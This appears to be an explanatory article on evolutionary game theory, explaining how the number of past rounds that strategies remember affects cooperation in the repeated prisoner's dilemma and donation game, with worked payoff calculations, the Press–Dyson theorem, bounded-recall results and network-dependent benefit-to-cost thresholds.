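# How memory length affects cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and why longer memory helps only when interactions last

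## What game is being played, and what does it mean to remember n rounds?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of two parties who meet repeatedly, both gain if they help each other, and each save something by not helping. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) studied populations whose members play this game and tend to copy the strategies that earn more. Cooperation took hold more easily when the available strategies could use more past rounds, provided the game never ended and nobody made a mistake. The advantage of longer memory faded when encounters were likely to be short.

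### The donation game

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Most work on memory length uses a simple version, the donation game. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player b. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, assume b > c > 0, as nearly everyone does, and the payoffs to the player choosing the row are then:

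| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But a player who defects saves the cost c whatever the other player does, earning 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. If the players meet only once, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which neither player gains by switching strategy alone.

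In general, a prisoner's dilemma requires only that unilateral defection yield the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and unilateral cooperation. For repeated play, theorists usually also require that taking turns exploiting each other not beat steady cooperation. The donation game adds the condition that defecting always saves exactly c. As LaPorte and colleagues point out, a player's earnings over many rounds then depend only on how often each side cooperates, not on when. The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is therefore the natural measure of the potential gain from cooperation.

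### How long the game lasts

When the game is repeated, players have a reason to cooperate because a player who defects in one round may meet defection in the next. A known final round removes that reason. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so self-interested players defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use this argument to explain why the models leave the number of rounds uncertain.

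A continuation probability, δ, usually determines how long the game lasts. After each round, another follows with probability δ, and otherwise the game ends. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), or 2 rounds at δ = 0.5, 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Actual lengths vary widely around these averages. At δ = 0.5, for example, half of all games end after one round.

At δ = 1 the game never stops and total payoffs would grow without limit, so theorists compare average payoffs per round instead. Many evolutionary models assume δ = 1, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) still describes an infinitely repeated game without discounting as a standard assumption.

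Economists often call both cases "infinitely repeated", which causes confusion. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) use "randomly terminated", "indefinite" and "infinitely repeated" interchangeably, treating the last as the name of a theory and not as a description of what happens in the laboratory. This usage has a mathematical basis, because a player who expects the game to stop with probability 1−δ after each round adds up payoffs in the same way as a player in an endless game who values each round at δ times the one before. García and van Veelen note that, for this reason, the game with a random ending is also called an infinitely repeated game with discounting. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022) use both terms together in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated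 games*, writing that experiments on infinitely repeated games typically consist of several indefinitely repeated games.

Calling a game with continuation probability δ below 1 "infinitely repeated" is usually harmless, but it causes problems when the question is about memory, because an endless game always supplies enough history to fill any finite memory and a two-round game does not. The experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled use values of δ up to 0.95, or 20 expected rounds, which is far from an endless game. From here on, "infinitely repeated" means δ = 1, and "indefinitely repeated" means δ is below 1.

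### Rules that look back one round

A strategy for the repeated game is a complete rule for choosing moves. A memory-1 strategy uses only the previous round, which had one of four outcomes: CC, CD, DC or DD. The player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated and the other player defected". The strategy needs a response to each outcome, plus an opening move for the first round.

Responses are probabilities of cooperating. In a deterministic strategy every one of them is 0 or 1, and the player always does the same thing in the same circumstances. A stochastic strategy can have values in between. The best-known one-round strategies look like this:

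| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Its generous variant does the same but forgives a defection with some probability q between 0 and 1, which makes it the only stochastic strategy in the table. Win-stay lose-shift is named for the rule its four numbers describe: the player repeats their own last move after a good payoff (b or b − c) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −c). A grim player cooperates until someone defects and then never cooperates again. This takes only one round of memory because the player defects after any round in which they defected themselves.

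That trick depends on seeing both players' moves. A reactive-1 strategy uses only the other player's last move, so its response after CC must equal its response after DC, and its response after CD must equal its response after DD. Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and the two unconditional strategies meet this condition. Every reactive-1 strategy is also a memory-1 strategy, but some memory-1 strategies, such as win-stay lose-shift and grim, are not reactive-1.

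### Rules that look back further

The definitions extend to any number of rounds. *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) defines a memory-n strategy as a list of cooperation probabilities, one for each possible record of what both players did in the last n rounds. A reactive-n strategy has one probability for each possible record of the other player's last n moves alone. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) gives two reactive-2 examples. Tit-for-two-tats defects only if the other player defected in both of the last two rounds, and two-tits-for-tat defects if the other player defected in either of them. Neither is possible with one round of memory. For instance, after a round of DC, a two-tits-for-tat player has just punished a defection and must defect again if that was the first punishment,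 but cooperate if it was the second. The last round is the same in both cases, so a player who remembers only that round can't tell which move to make.

Memory here means memory of past moves. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) is instead about how many past payoffs people need to recall when they decide whose strategy to copy.

Longer memory multiplies the possible rules at a startling rate. Each round has four outcomes, so n rounds have 4ⁿ possible records. A deterministic rule picks C or D for each record, which makes 2 to the power 4ⁿ rules. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, give the totals for memory-n rules, and the same reasoning with 2ⁿ records gives the reactive ones:

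| Rounds remembered | Records of both players' moves | Deterministic memory-n rules | Deterministic reactive-n rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 256 |

The deterministic strategies that remember one round are few enough to list in full. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) lists all sixteen, only five of which have names. There are infinitely many stochastic strategies at every memory length. We can picture the memory-1 strategies as the points of a four-dimensional cube, with the sixteen deterministic rules at its corners and a player who tosses a coin every round at its centre. For memory-2 the cube has 16 dimensions, and for memory-3 it has 64.

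These counts cover only responses, and including opening moves makes them larger, because a memory-3 player doesn't have a full record until after three rounds. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran early simulations of evolving memory-3 strategies. García and van Veelen write that each strategy was coded with 64 entries for the responses and 6 for the opening. That makes 2⁷⁰ possible strategies, 64 times as many as with the responses alone.

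The sets are also nested. Any memory-1 strategy is a memory-2 strategy that ignores the older round, so allowing a longer memory keeps all the old strategies and adds so many new ones that the old ones become a tiny minority. When Sun and colleagues compare memory lengths, they compare these whole sets rather than individual strategies, such as tit-for-tat and one cleverer rival.

### Mistakes

Players may also fail to make the move they intend. Game theorists call this a "trembling hand" and usually assume that a player makes the opposite of the intended move with probability ε, the error rate. A player who intends to cooperate with probability p then cooperates with probability (1−2ε)p + ε. With ε = 0.01, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 0.99 after the other player cooperates and 0.01 after the other player defects. At ε = 0.5, the largest value that Sun and colleagues allow,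 a player cooperates with probability 0.5 regardless of intention.

### From strategies to payoffs

Suppose both players have fixed memory-1 strategies, with response probabilities p for player 1 and q for player 2. The probabilities for each round then depend only on the outcome of the previous one, which makes the game a Markov chain. Its four states are CC, CD, DC and DD, with player 1's move written first.

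Say the last round was CD. Player 1 now cooperates with the probability listed under CD. Player 2 saw the same round from the other side, as DC, and cooperates with the probability listed under DC. Since they choose independently, the chances for the next round are products:

- CC follows with probability p(CD) × q(DC)
- CD follows with probability p(CD) × (1 − q(DC))
- DC follows with probability (1 − p(CD)) × q(DC)
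- DD follows with probability (1 − p(CD)) × (1 − q(DC))

These four numbers form one row of a four-by-four table M, the transition matrix. The other three rows are built the same way. The opening moves determine v₀, the list of chances of the four outcomes in round one.

For an indefinitely repeated game, Sun and colleagues then calculate

v = (1−δ) v₀ (I − δM)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. The formula looks less forbidding when written out as a sum: v = (1−δ)(v₀ + δv₀M + δ²v₀M² + …). The first term is what happens in round one. The second is what happens in round two, multiplied by the probability δ that there is a round two, and so on. The factor (1−δ) divides the total by the expected number of rounds. Each of the four entries of v is therefore the expected number of rounds with that outcome as a share of the expected number of all rounds.

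Player 1 earns (b−c) times the share of CC, minus c times the share of CD, plus b times the share of DC. Player 1's cooperation rate is the share of CC plus the share of CD.

Tit-for-tat against always defect is the simplest case in which the outcome changes between rounds. In round one the tit-for-tat player cooperates and the other defects, so v₀ has probability 1 on CD. The chain then moves to DD with certainty, because the tit-for-tat player copies the defection, and stays there. The first round has weight 1−δ and all later rounds together have weight δ, so v has 1−δ on CD, δ on DD and zero elsewhere.

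| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rounds | 2 | 10 |
| Share of CD | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of DD | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tit-for-tat player earns per round | −0.5c | −0.1c |
| Defector earns per round | 0.5b | 0.1b |
| Each of two tit-for-tat players would earn | b − c | b − c |

A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b only once, however long the game lasts, but the cooperation it gives up is worth more as δ rises. Let b = 1.5 and c = 1. At δ = 0.5, the defector earns 0.75 per round, while a tit-for-tat player in its place would earn 0.5, so defection does better. At δ = 0.9, the defector earns only 0.15, while the tit-for-tat player would still earn 0.5. In general, tit-for-tat does better against a tit-for-tat player than defection does when b − c > (1−δ)b, or δ > c/b.

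The same method works for other pairings. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate in their paper on payoff memory that if the player facing the defector forgives with probability q, the defector's payoff rises to (1−δ+δq)b per round. Cooperating with a generous player then earns more than exploiting one only if q is below 1 − c/(δb). A win-stay lose-shift player does worse against a defector. After CD this player shifts to defection, gets a low payoff from DD too, and shifts back to cooperation, so play alternates between CD and DD until the game ends. The defector earns b/(1+δ) per round, which is 0.67b at δ = 0.5 and 0.53b at δ = 0.9.

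At δ = 1 the formula fails because it multiplies zero by an inverse that does not exist, and the method that replaces it depends on whether players make errors. With errors, every outcome can follow every other, and the chain settles into the same long-run shares wherever it starts, so Hilbe and colleagues can ignore the first n rounds. Without errors, deterministic players eventually repeat a cycle of outcomes, which determines the shares and may depend on how they open. For example, two players with tit-for-tat responses cooperate forever if both open with cooperation and defect forever if both open with defection. Because the opening move can matter even in a game with infinitely many rounds, Sun and colleagues keep it as part of the strategy.

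With longer memories, each state of the chain is a record of all the remembered rounds instead of a single round, so the matrix grows from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 for two rounds and 64 × 64 for three. A computer can easily handle any one of these matrices, but the number of pairs of strategies is a harder obstacle. Studying evolution requires knowing how strategies do against one another, and three rounds of memory allow more than 10³⁸ pairings. Murase and Baek did search the full memory-3 set on a supercomputer, but they were looking for strategies with certain fixed properties, so the work grew with the number of strategies rather than the number of pairs.

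## Why was one round of memory long thought to be enough?

Theorists of evolving cooperation have mostly worked with strategies that remember only one round. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, attributes this to the limited rationality of living things, and notes that one-round strategies include grim, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, all of which can form cooperative Nash equilibria. Two mathematical arguments also made the restriction seem safe. One concerns how long a game must last for cooperation to be possible, and the other concerns what a player gains by remembering more than the opponent does. Both are sound, but they apply more narrowly than people often assume.

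### How likely another round must be

Assume that nobody makes mistakes and that each player sees every move the other makes. Two players have been cooperating in every round, and one of them thinks about defecting. Defecting saves c today. The worst possible consequence is that the other player never cooperates again, which costs the defector b − c in every later round. Since the game reaches those rounds with probabilities δ, δ² and so on, the expected loss is δ(b−c) + δ²(b−c) + … = δ(b−c)/(1−δ). Steady cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium only if

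c ≤ δ(b−c)/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives c − δc ≤ δb − δc, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, another round must follow with probability at least 1/3, so games must last at least 1.5 rounds on average. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the probability must be at least 2/3, so the average must be at least 3 rounds.

This calculation doesn't include memory length, because the worst that even a player with a perfect record of a thousand rounds can do to a defector is withhold all future cooperation.

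When δ is below c/b, no strategies can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, even in a lesser pattern such as taking turns, however good the players' memories are. To see why, count the acts of cooperation that a player can expect to make from a given point in the game onwards, weighting each by the chance that the game lasts that long. Let K be the largest such count that either player reaches at any point in play. Cooperating as planned lowers that player's expected payoff by cK. Defecting from then on would avoid this loss and forgo, at most, the other player's cooperation from the next round onwards, which is worth no more than δbK because the other player's count never exceeds K either. In equilibrium, then, cK ≤ δbK, so if δ is below c/b, K must be 0 and neither player ever cooperates.

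One round of memory is enough to reach the bound. A grim player punishes a single defection as harshly as possible, so the defector suffers the whole loss calculated above. Tit-for-tat also reaches the bound. Against a tit-for-tat player, a player who cooperates gives up c today and gains b tomorrow if the game continues, regardless of what happens in other rounds. Each act of cooperation therefore has an expected net gain of δb − c, so once δ exceeds c/b, cooperating in every round is best. No deviation does better, whether it is occasional defection or the permanent defection considered earlier.

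Some one-round strategies need a higher δ to sustain cooperation. Two win-stay lose-shift players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, so a player who defects alone gains c in that round and loses only b − c in the next. Cooperation then requires δ ≥ c/(b−c), which is 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1, compared with 1/3 for grim and tit-for-tat. But grim and tit-for-tat already sustain cooperation at every δ where any strategy can, so longer memory cannot widen the range of δ in which cooperation is possible.

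### What economists found about bounded recall

Economists have asked more broadly which average payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium if δ is close to 1. Their answers, known as folk theorems, are roughly that players can sustain almost any combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, which is zero in the donation game. Economists usually also require subgame perfection, meaning that the strategies form an equilibrium after every possible history, even one in which someone has broken the rules. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. Grim is subgame perfect, because once both players are defecting forever, neither gains by cooperating alone. Tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect when δ is above c/b. If one player defects once, the other is supposed to retaliate, which starts an endless exchange of alternating defections, but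 would earn more by continuing to cooperate.

In 1981 the game theorist Robert Aumann suggested that limiting players' memory might shrink this huge set of equilibria. In *Repeated games with one-memory*, Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) showed that even limiting memory to one round need not shrink it if players choose from a continuum of actions, such as how much to give. (For two-player games they needed an extra condition on punishments.) Players can then give very slightly more or less than the agreed amount, and these small differences can encode the entire history of the game in the last round's moves.

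Players who can only cooperate or defect have no such code. *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with two players who take turns cooperating, in the pattern CD, DC, CD, DC, with player 1's move first. They agree to defect forever if anyone departs from the pattern. Now suppose that they remember three rounds, and that these are DD, CD, DC. The DD doesn't fit, so both should defect. But the next step in the pattern would have been CD. If player 1 cooperates anyway while player 2 defects as agreed, the DD drops out of memory, the record becomes CD, DC, CD, and the turn-taking resumes. Player 1 would gladly lose c once to escape permanent punishment. The same problem arises with a memory of four rounds, or four hundred, when the DD is further back.

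Barlo and colleagues solved this problem with fixed sequences of moves, which they compare to rituals. The players repeat these sequences every so often, and the moves reveal which phase of the agreement the players are in. Patient players can then come as close as they like to any payoffs above the minimum with a finite memory, whose length depends only on how close they want to come. The published version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016), extended the result to players who can randomise.

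So two players who want to cooperate in every round need to remember only the previous round, while more elaborate arrangements may need longer memory. This assumes that players see each other's moves accurately. In a 2005 study that Barlo and colleagues describe, Cole and Kocherlakota considered players who see only a noisy public signal of those moves. For some parameter values, permanent defection was the only symmetric equilibrium with any finite memory, however patient the players were, although unlimited memory allowed others.

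### The Press–Dyson theorem

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that when two players repeat the same game indefinitely, remembering more than the opponent gives a player no advantage. This differs from bridge, where a player who remembers every card has a clear advantage over one who remembers only the last trick.

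Player X has a shorter memory than player Y. Both remember the recent history H₀, but only Y remembers the older history H₁. The proof has four steps.

1. Each round's payoffs depend only on that round's two moves, x and y. Long-run scores therefore depend only on how often each pair of moves occurs, which is the average of P(x, y | H₀, H₁) over all histories, in the proportions in which they arise.
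2. The players choose independently, and X can't react to H₁. So P(x, y | H₀, H₁) = P(x | H₀) × P(y | H₀, H₁).
3. Group together all histories with the same recent part H₀. Within a group, X's term is constant, and Y's term averages out to P(y | H₀) = Σ P(y | H₀, H₁) P(H₁ | H₀), where the sum runs over all older histories H₁.
4. This average assigns one probability to each recent history, so it is itself a short-memory strategy. If Y switches to it, every pair of moves occurs as often as before, and both players' scores stay the same.

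For example, if X ignores the past and cooperates with probability p in every round, while Y plays tit-for-two-tats, Y defects only after X has defected twice in a row. That happens with probability (1−p)², so Y cooperates in a share 1 − (1−p)² of rounds, or 75% if p = 0.5. If Y instead ignored the past and cooperated at random 75% of the time, neither player's average payoff would change.

Press and Dyson needed the theorem for their main discovery, the zero-determinant strategies, with which one player can enforce a fixed relation between the two scores. They used a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In one of their examples, X cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD. X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is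 then three times Y's, whatever Y does. Y does best by always cooperating, which yields about 1.91 for Y and 3.73 for X. The donation game has a less exploitative example. If X plays generous tit-for-tat and forgives with probability q = 1 − c/b, Y gets exactly b − c per round in an endless game whatever Y does, because the benefit Y gains by cooperating just covers the cost. Press and Dyson write that the player with the shortest memory "sets the rules of the game", in the sense that Y can't escape such a constraint by remembering more, since any long-memory strategy has a short-memory equivalent.

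Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) write in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* that the theorem led researchers to concentrate even more on memory-1 strategies. The Max Planck Society's *Players Can Succeed with Less Memory in Game Settings* (2025) gives the usual popular interpretation of the theorem, that having more memory than the opponent gives a player no strategic advantage.

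That reading leaves out the theorem's assumptions. The game is endless, scores are long-run averages, X keeps to one strategy, and there are only two players. The number of players matters at the third step. If Y and a third player, Z, both remember H₁, they can coordinate on it, and averaging over H₁ leaves their moves correlated in a way that two independent short-memory strategies can't reproduce. Mailath and Olszewski's *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall* cites several studies in which players with long recall use this sort of hidden coordination to push opponents with shorter recall below the payoff those opponents could otherwise guarantee themselves.

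For evolution, the theorem's most important limit is that it guarantees Y a short-memory substitute against each opponent X separately, but not a single substitute that works against all of them. In the coin example, Y's substitute cooperates 75% of the time if p = 0.5 but 96% of the time if p = 0.8. To imitate tit-for-two-tats against all these opponents, a generous tit-for-tat player would have to forgive with probability q = p, so it would need a different q for each one. Press and Dyson note that Y would have to play or simulate the game for a long time to work out the substitute.

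### How much memory does a best reply need?

Press and Dyson showed how to match whatever score Y was getting, but a player usually wants the highest score possible. In *Should I Remember More Than You?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený asked whether getting that score ever takes more memory than the opponent has.

They treated the fixed opponent as part of the environment. If the opponent remembers k rounds, only those rounds affect its behaviour. The player then faces a one-person problem with a finite number of states, one for each possible record of k rounds. Each move brings a payoff and leads to a new state. This is a Markov decision process, and mathematicians had known since the 1960s that such a problem has an optimal plan that depends only on the current state and never randomises. So every memory-k strategy has a deterministic memory-k best reply. Unlike Press and Dyson's proof, this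 one covers games with δ below 1 as well as endless ones.

The result extends to opponents with other kinds of limited memory, provided they can update what they remember using only their previous memory and the latest round. An opponent who remembers the last k rounds can do this by dropping the oldest round and adding the newest. Levínský and colleagues give an example in which the condition fails. The opponent rewards a player for choosing action 1 in the first round, and again for choosing action 2 in the third, but the opponent's way of classifying histories does not distinguish the two rounds. A player who classified histories the same way would have to act alike in both rounds and could not earn both rewards, so the player does better by remembering more than the opponent.

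The theorem also makes equilibria much easier to check. A memory-1 strategy is an equilibrium if none of the sixteen deterministic memory-1 rules earns more against it than it earns against itself, so the infinitely many other strategies don't need to be tested.

Sometimes a player needs less memory than the opponent. In *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025) studied endless additive games, in which each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own move and one that depends on the other's. The donation game is one example. They proved that against an opponent who uses a reactive-n strategy, there is always a best reply that uses only the player's own last n−1 moves.

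The proof splits a repeating cycle of moves into two simpler ones. A reactive-3 opponent responds only to the player's last three moves, so by the earlier theorem the player has a deterministic best reply that also depends only on those moves. The moves it produces must eventually repeat. Suppose the cycle is CCCD. After two cooperations in a row, the player sometimes cooperates again and sometimes defects, and must remember a third move to know which to do. Lesigang and colleagues split this cycle into endless C and a repeating CCD. Because payoffs are additive, the payoff of CCCD is a weighted average of the payoffs of these two cycles, with weights 1/4 and 3/4. An average can't exceed both of its parts, so at least one of the simpler cycles does as well as CCCD or better. Repeating the split eventually produces a best reply that never needs the third move. One can then test whether a reactive-3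 strategy is an equilibrium by trying 16 rules instead of 256.

When n = 1, the player needs no memory, and either always cooperating or always defecting is a best reply. But the result depends on both conditions. In some prisoner's dilemmas, though never in donation games, taking turns yields a higher payoff than steady cooperation. The best reply to tit-for-tat is then to alternate, which requires the player to remember their own last move. The result also does not hold in general against memory-n strategies.

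### Contests between players with unequal memory

Players may not find a best reply with little memory, even if one exists. Schmid and colleagues studied players of the endless donation game who search for good strategies by trial and error and differ in which strategies they can try. They compared three sets of strategies: unconditional strategies, which use no memory and cooperate with a fixed probability; reactive-1 strategies; and memory-1 strategies.

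Two players start with random strategies from their own sets. At each step, one of them draws a new random strategy from the same set and compares its payoff with the current strategy's. The higher the new payoff, the more likely the player is to switch. The selection strength, β, determines how much payoffs affect this choice. At β = 0 the player chooses purely by chance, and when β is large the player almost always picks the better strategy. The simulations ran for a billion steps, and the table gives some average payoffs per round for b = 1 and β = 100.

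| Player's strategies | Against memory-1, c = 0.2 | Against reactive-1, c = 0.2 | Against unconditional, c = 0.2 | Against memory-1, c = 0.5 | Against reactive-1, c = 0.5 | Against unconditional, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory-1** | 0.478 | 0.377 | 0.240 | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
| **Reactive-1** | 0.402 | 0.382 | 0.246 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.060 |
| **Unconditional** | 0.177 | 0.138 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.010 |

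Two memory-1 players do better together than two players from either of the smaller sets. But when a memory-1 player meets a reactive-1 player, the reactive-1 player does better, by 0.402 to 0.377 at a cost of c = 0.2 and by 0.142 to 0.091 at c = 0.5. At this selection strength, the reactive-1 player did better at every cost Schmid and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.9.

Schmid and colleagues then let the strategy sets compete in a large population, with the more successful sets becoming more common. When the cost of cooperation is c = 0.5, a reactive-1 player among memory-1 players earns 0.142, more than the 0.135 that memory-1 players earn from one another, so reactive-1 players spread. Once they have taken over, everyone earns only 0.114. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma. At c = 0.2, reactive-1 players do not spread, because a newcomer would earn 0.402 while the memory-1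 residents earn 0.478. In general, memory-1 players competed successfully only when the cost of cooperation was low and selection was strong. Under very weak selection, unconditional players won.

This happens even though a memory-1 player could always copy the simpler behaviour, because that behaviour is harder for it to find. A random memory-1 strategy consists of four random numbers and usually cooperates at a middling rate, whereas a random unconditional strategy is a single number, which is much more likely to be close to 0 or 1. When cooperation is hard to sustain, switching quickly to near-total defection helps, and players with fewer numbers to adjust can do so sooner.

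Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing four numbers for every player. When reactive-1 players averaged their numbers in pairs and unconditional players averaged all four, extreme strategies became rare in the smaller sets too. The memory dilemma disappeared and memory-1 players won. When players with smaller sets instead picked the most extreme of their numbers, the dilemma came back. The handicap therefore came from the size of the set that players had to search rather than from remembering itself. This is a reason for caution about longer memories, because the sets grow so fast, and a comparison of memory-2 with memory-1 players gave similar results. But the finding applies to a particular way of searching, and it doesn't remove the advantage that players with larger sets have among themselves.

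### From one opponent to a population

Neither argument for one-round memory settles which strategies a population will come to use. The bound δ ≥ c/b marks where cooperation is possible, but permanent defection is an equilibrium at every δ. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, worked out every symmetric equilibrium among reactive-1 strategies in endless additive games. Applied to the donation game, their conditions give three families:

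- **Full cooperation:** the player always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection cooperates with probability at most 1 − c/b.
- **Full defection:** the player never cooperates after a defection, and after cooperation cooperates with probability at most c/b.
- **Indifference:** the player is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection by exactly c/b, so that the other player earns the same whatever they do.

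All three families exist for the same b and c, and the equilibrium conditions don't show which one to expect. In simulations of a donation game with an extra, half-cooperative action, Lesigang and colleagues found that a family's frequency depended on how easily its members arose by random trial and how well they resisted invasion by new strategies.

Another limitation of the Press–Dyson theorem is that it deals with only one opponent at a time. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, constructed a tournament in which a player meets nine opponents of one type and one of another, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in Press and Dyson's examples. The best reply to the common type is to always cooperate, which earns 2.0 per round, and the best reply to the rare type is to always defect, which earns 4.0. Among deterministic one-round strategies,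 tit-for-tat did best over the whole tournament, averaging 1.90, and Wang and Lin found a stochastic one that reached 2.02. Extra memory would not help against either type alone, but in this mixture a player with enough memory to work out which type they were facing could cooperate with the nine and defect against the one, averaging close to 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 2.2.

An evolving population contains a changing mix of strategies. A strategy that becomes common mostly meets copies of itself, so how it does against itself becomes crucial, as *The Art of War*, a study of longer-memory strategies in populations, points out. It must also cope with new strategies as they appear. A short-memory strategy that does as well as a long-memory one against the current opponent may do much worse against new opponents. Longer memory could therefore still affect how often a population cooperates, even though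 it doesn't lower the bound on δ and gives no advantage against a single fixed opponent.

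## Does cooperation rise with memory length when the game never ends and nobody errs?

Cooperation rises with memory length in the model of Sun and colleagues, who ask how large the benefit b must be, relative to the cost c, before a population cooperates in more than half of its moves. In a population of 50 where everyone plays with everyone else, b must exceed about 5.5c if players choose among the deterministic reactive-1 strategies, but 2.3c is enough if they choose among the deterministic memory-1 strategies. The required ratio falls further as the strategies depend on more rounds. This is consistent with the Press–Dyson theorem, because the required ratio is a property of a whole set of strategies in a changing population.

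### How strategies spread

Sun and colleagues place N players on a network. Each player has one strategy and uses it in a separate donation game with each neighbour. From time to time a player copies a neighbour's strategy, favouring neighbours who earn more. Occasionally a player instead switches to a random strategy from the permitted set.

Two limits make this process solvable. The first is weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect whom players copy. In the usual formula, a player who earns π attracts imitators in proportion to 1 + wπ, where w is close to 0. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak, in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, write that this could describe situations where payoff differences are small, strategies are similar, or people are confused about payoffs when they update their strategies.

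The second limit is rare mutation. A new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears, so everybody almost always uses the same strategy. When they do, the population's cooperation rate is that strategy's self-cooperation rate. Its long-run cooperation rate is the average of these rates, weighted by the fraction of time the population uses each strategy.

If payoffs had no effect, the population would use each strategy equally often and cooperate in exactly half of its moves. This is because swapping C and D throughout any strategy produces another strategy in the same set. If the first cooperates with a copy of itself 80% of the time, the second does so 20% of the time. The benefit-to-cost threshold is the ratio b/c at which selection switches from lowering cooperation below one half to raising it above one half.

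### What the network contributes

Sun and colleagues found that the threshold depends on only two numbers:

(b/c)* = (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L)

The indicator L depends on the strategy set, the continuation probability and the error rate, while the network coefficient τ depends only on who is in contact with whom.

τ is the threshold for players who meet once and can only cooperate or defect. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, showed how to calculate it for any network under weak selection. In their main version of the model, a randomly chosen player gives up their strategy and adopts a neighbour's. The player's neighbours therefore compete with one another to be copied, and two neighbours of the same player are two steps apart on the network. Cooperation spreads if a cooperator earns more on average than someone two steps away.

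Strategies spread by copying, so a cooperator's neighbours are likely to cooperate too. This is its one advantage over a player two steps away, whose neighbours are three steps from the cooperator and so less likely to cooperate. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average total time for which players one, two and three random steps apart use different strategies. Cooperation is then favoured if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, so b/c must exceed τ = t₂/(t₃ − t₁). On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, τ is k, so a large ring has τ = 2. Allen and colleagues also found that cooperation does best where people have strong ties to particular partners. Their formula is exact only for weak selection, but in their simulations it remained accurate when cooperating lowered a player's reproductive rate by 2.5%.

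τ can also be negative, as it is in a well-mixed population, where everyone is in contact with everyone else. A cooperator there pays c, and the other N − 1 players, all of them competitors, receive b/(N − 1) each on average. The cooperator falls behind them by c + b/(N − 1), and a larger benefit only makes this worse. Paying the cost would help only if b were negative and below −(N − 1)c, so that the act harmed others badly enough. This is why τ = −(N − 1) for a well-mixed population. Evolution can't favour one-shot cooperation there at any b, though it can favour spite.

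Some networks have an infinite τ. On a star, where many players are each connected only to a single hub, t₃ equals t₁ and selection favours neither cooperation nor spite.

### The published values

For the endless game without errors, Sun and colleagues report L = 5 for deterministic reactive-1 strategies and L = 529/239, or about 2.21, for deterministic memory-1 strategies. The table combines these values with τ for several networks. A "ceiling fan" is a star whose outer players are also connected in pairs. The stars and the ceiling fan in the table all have many outer players.

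| Contacts | τ | Threshold, one-shot game | Threshold, reactive-1 | Threshold, memory-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ring | 2 | 2 | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 1.39 |
| Ceiling fan | 8 | 8 | 3.15 | 1.83 |
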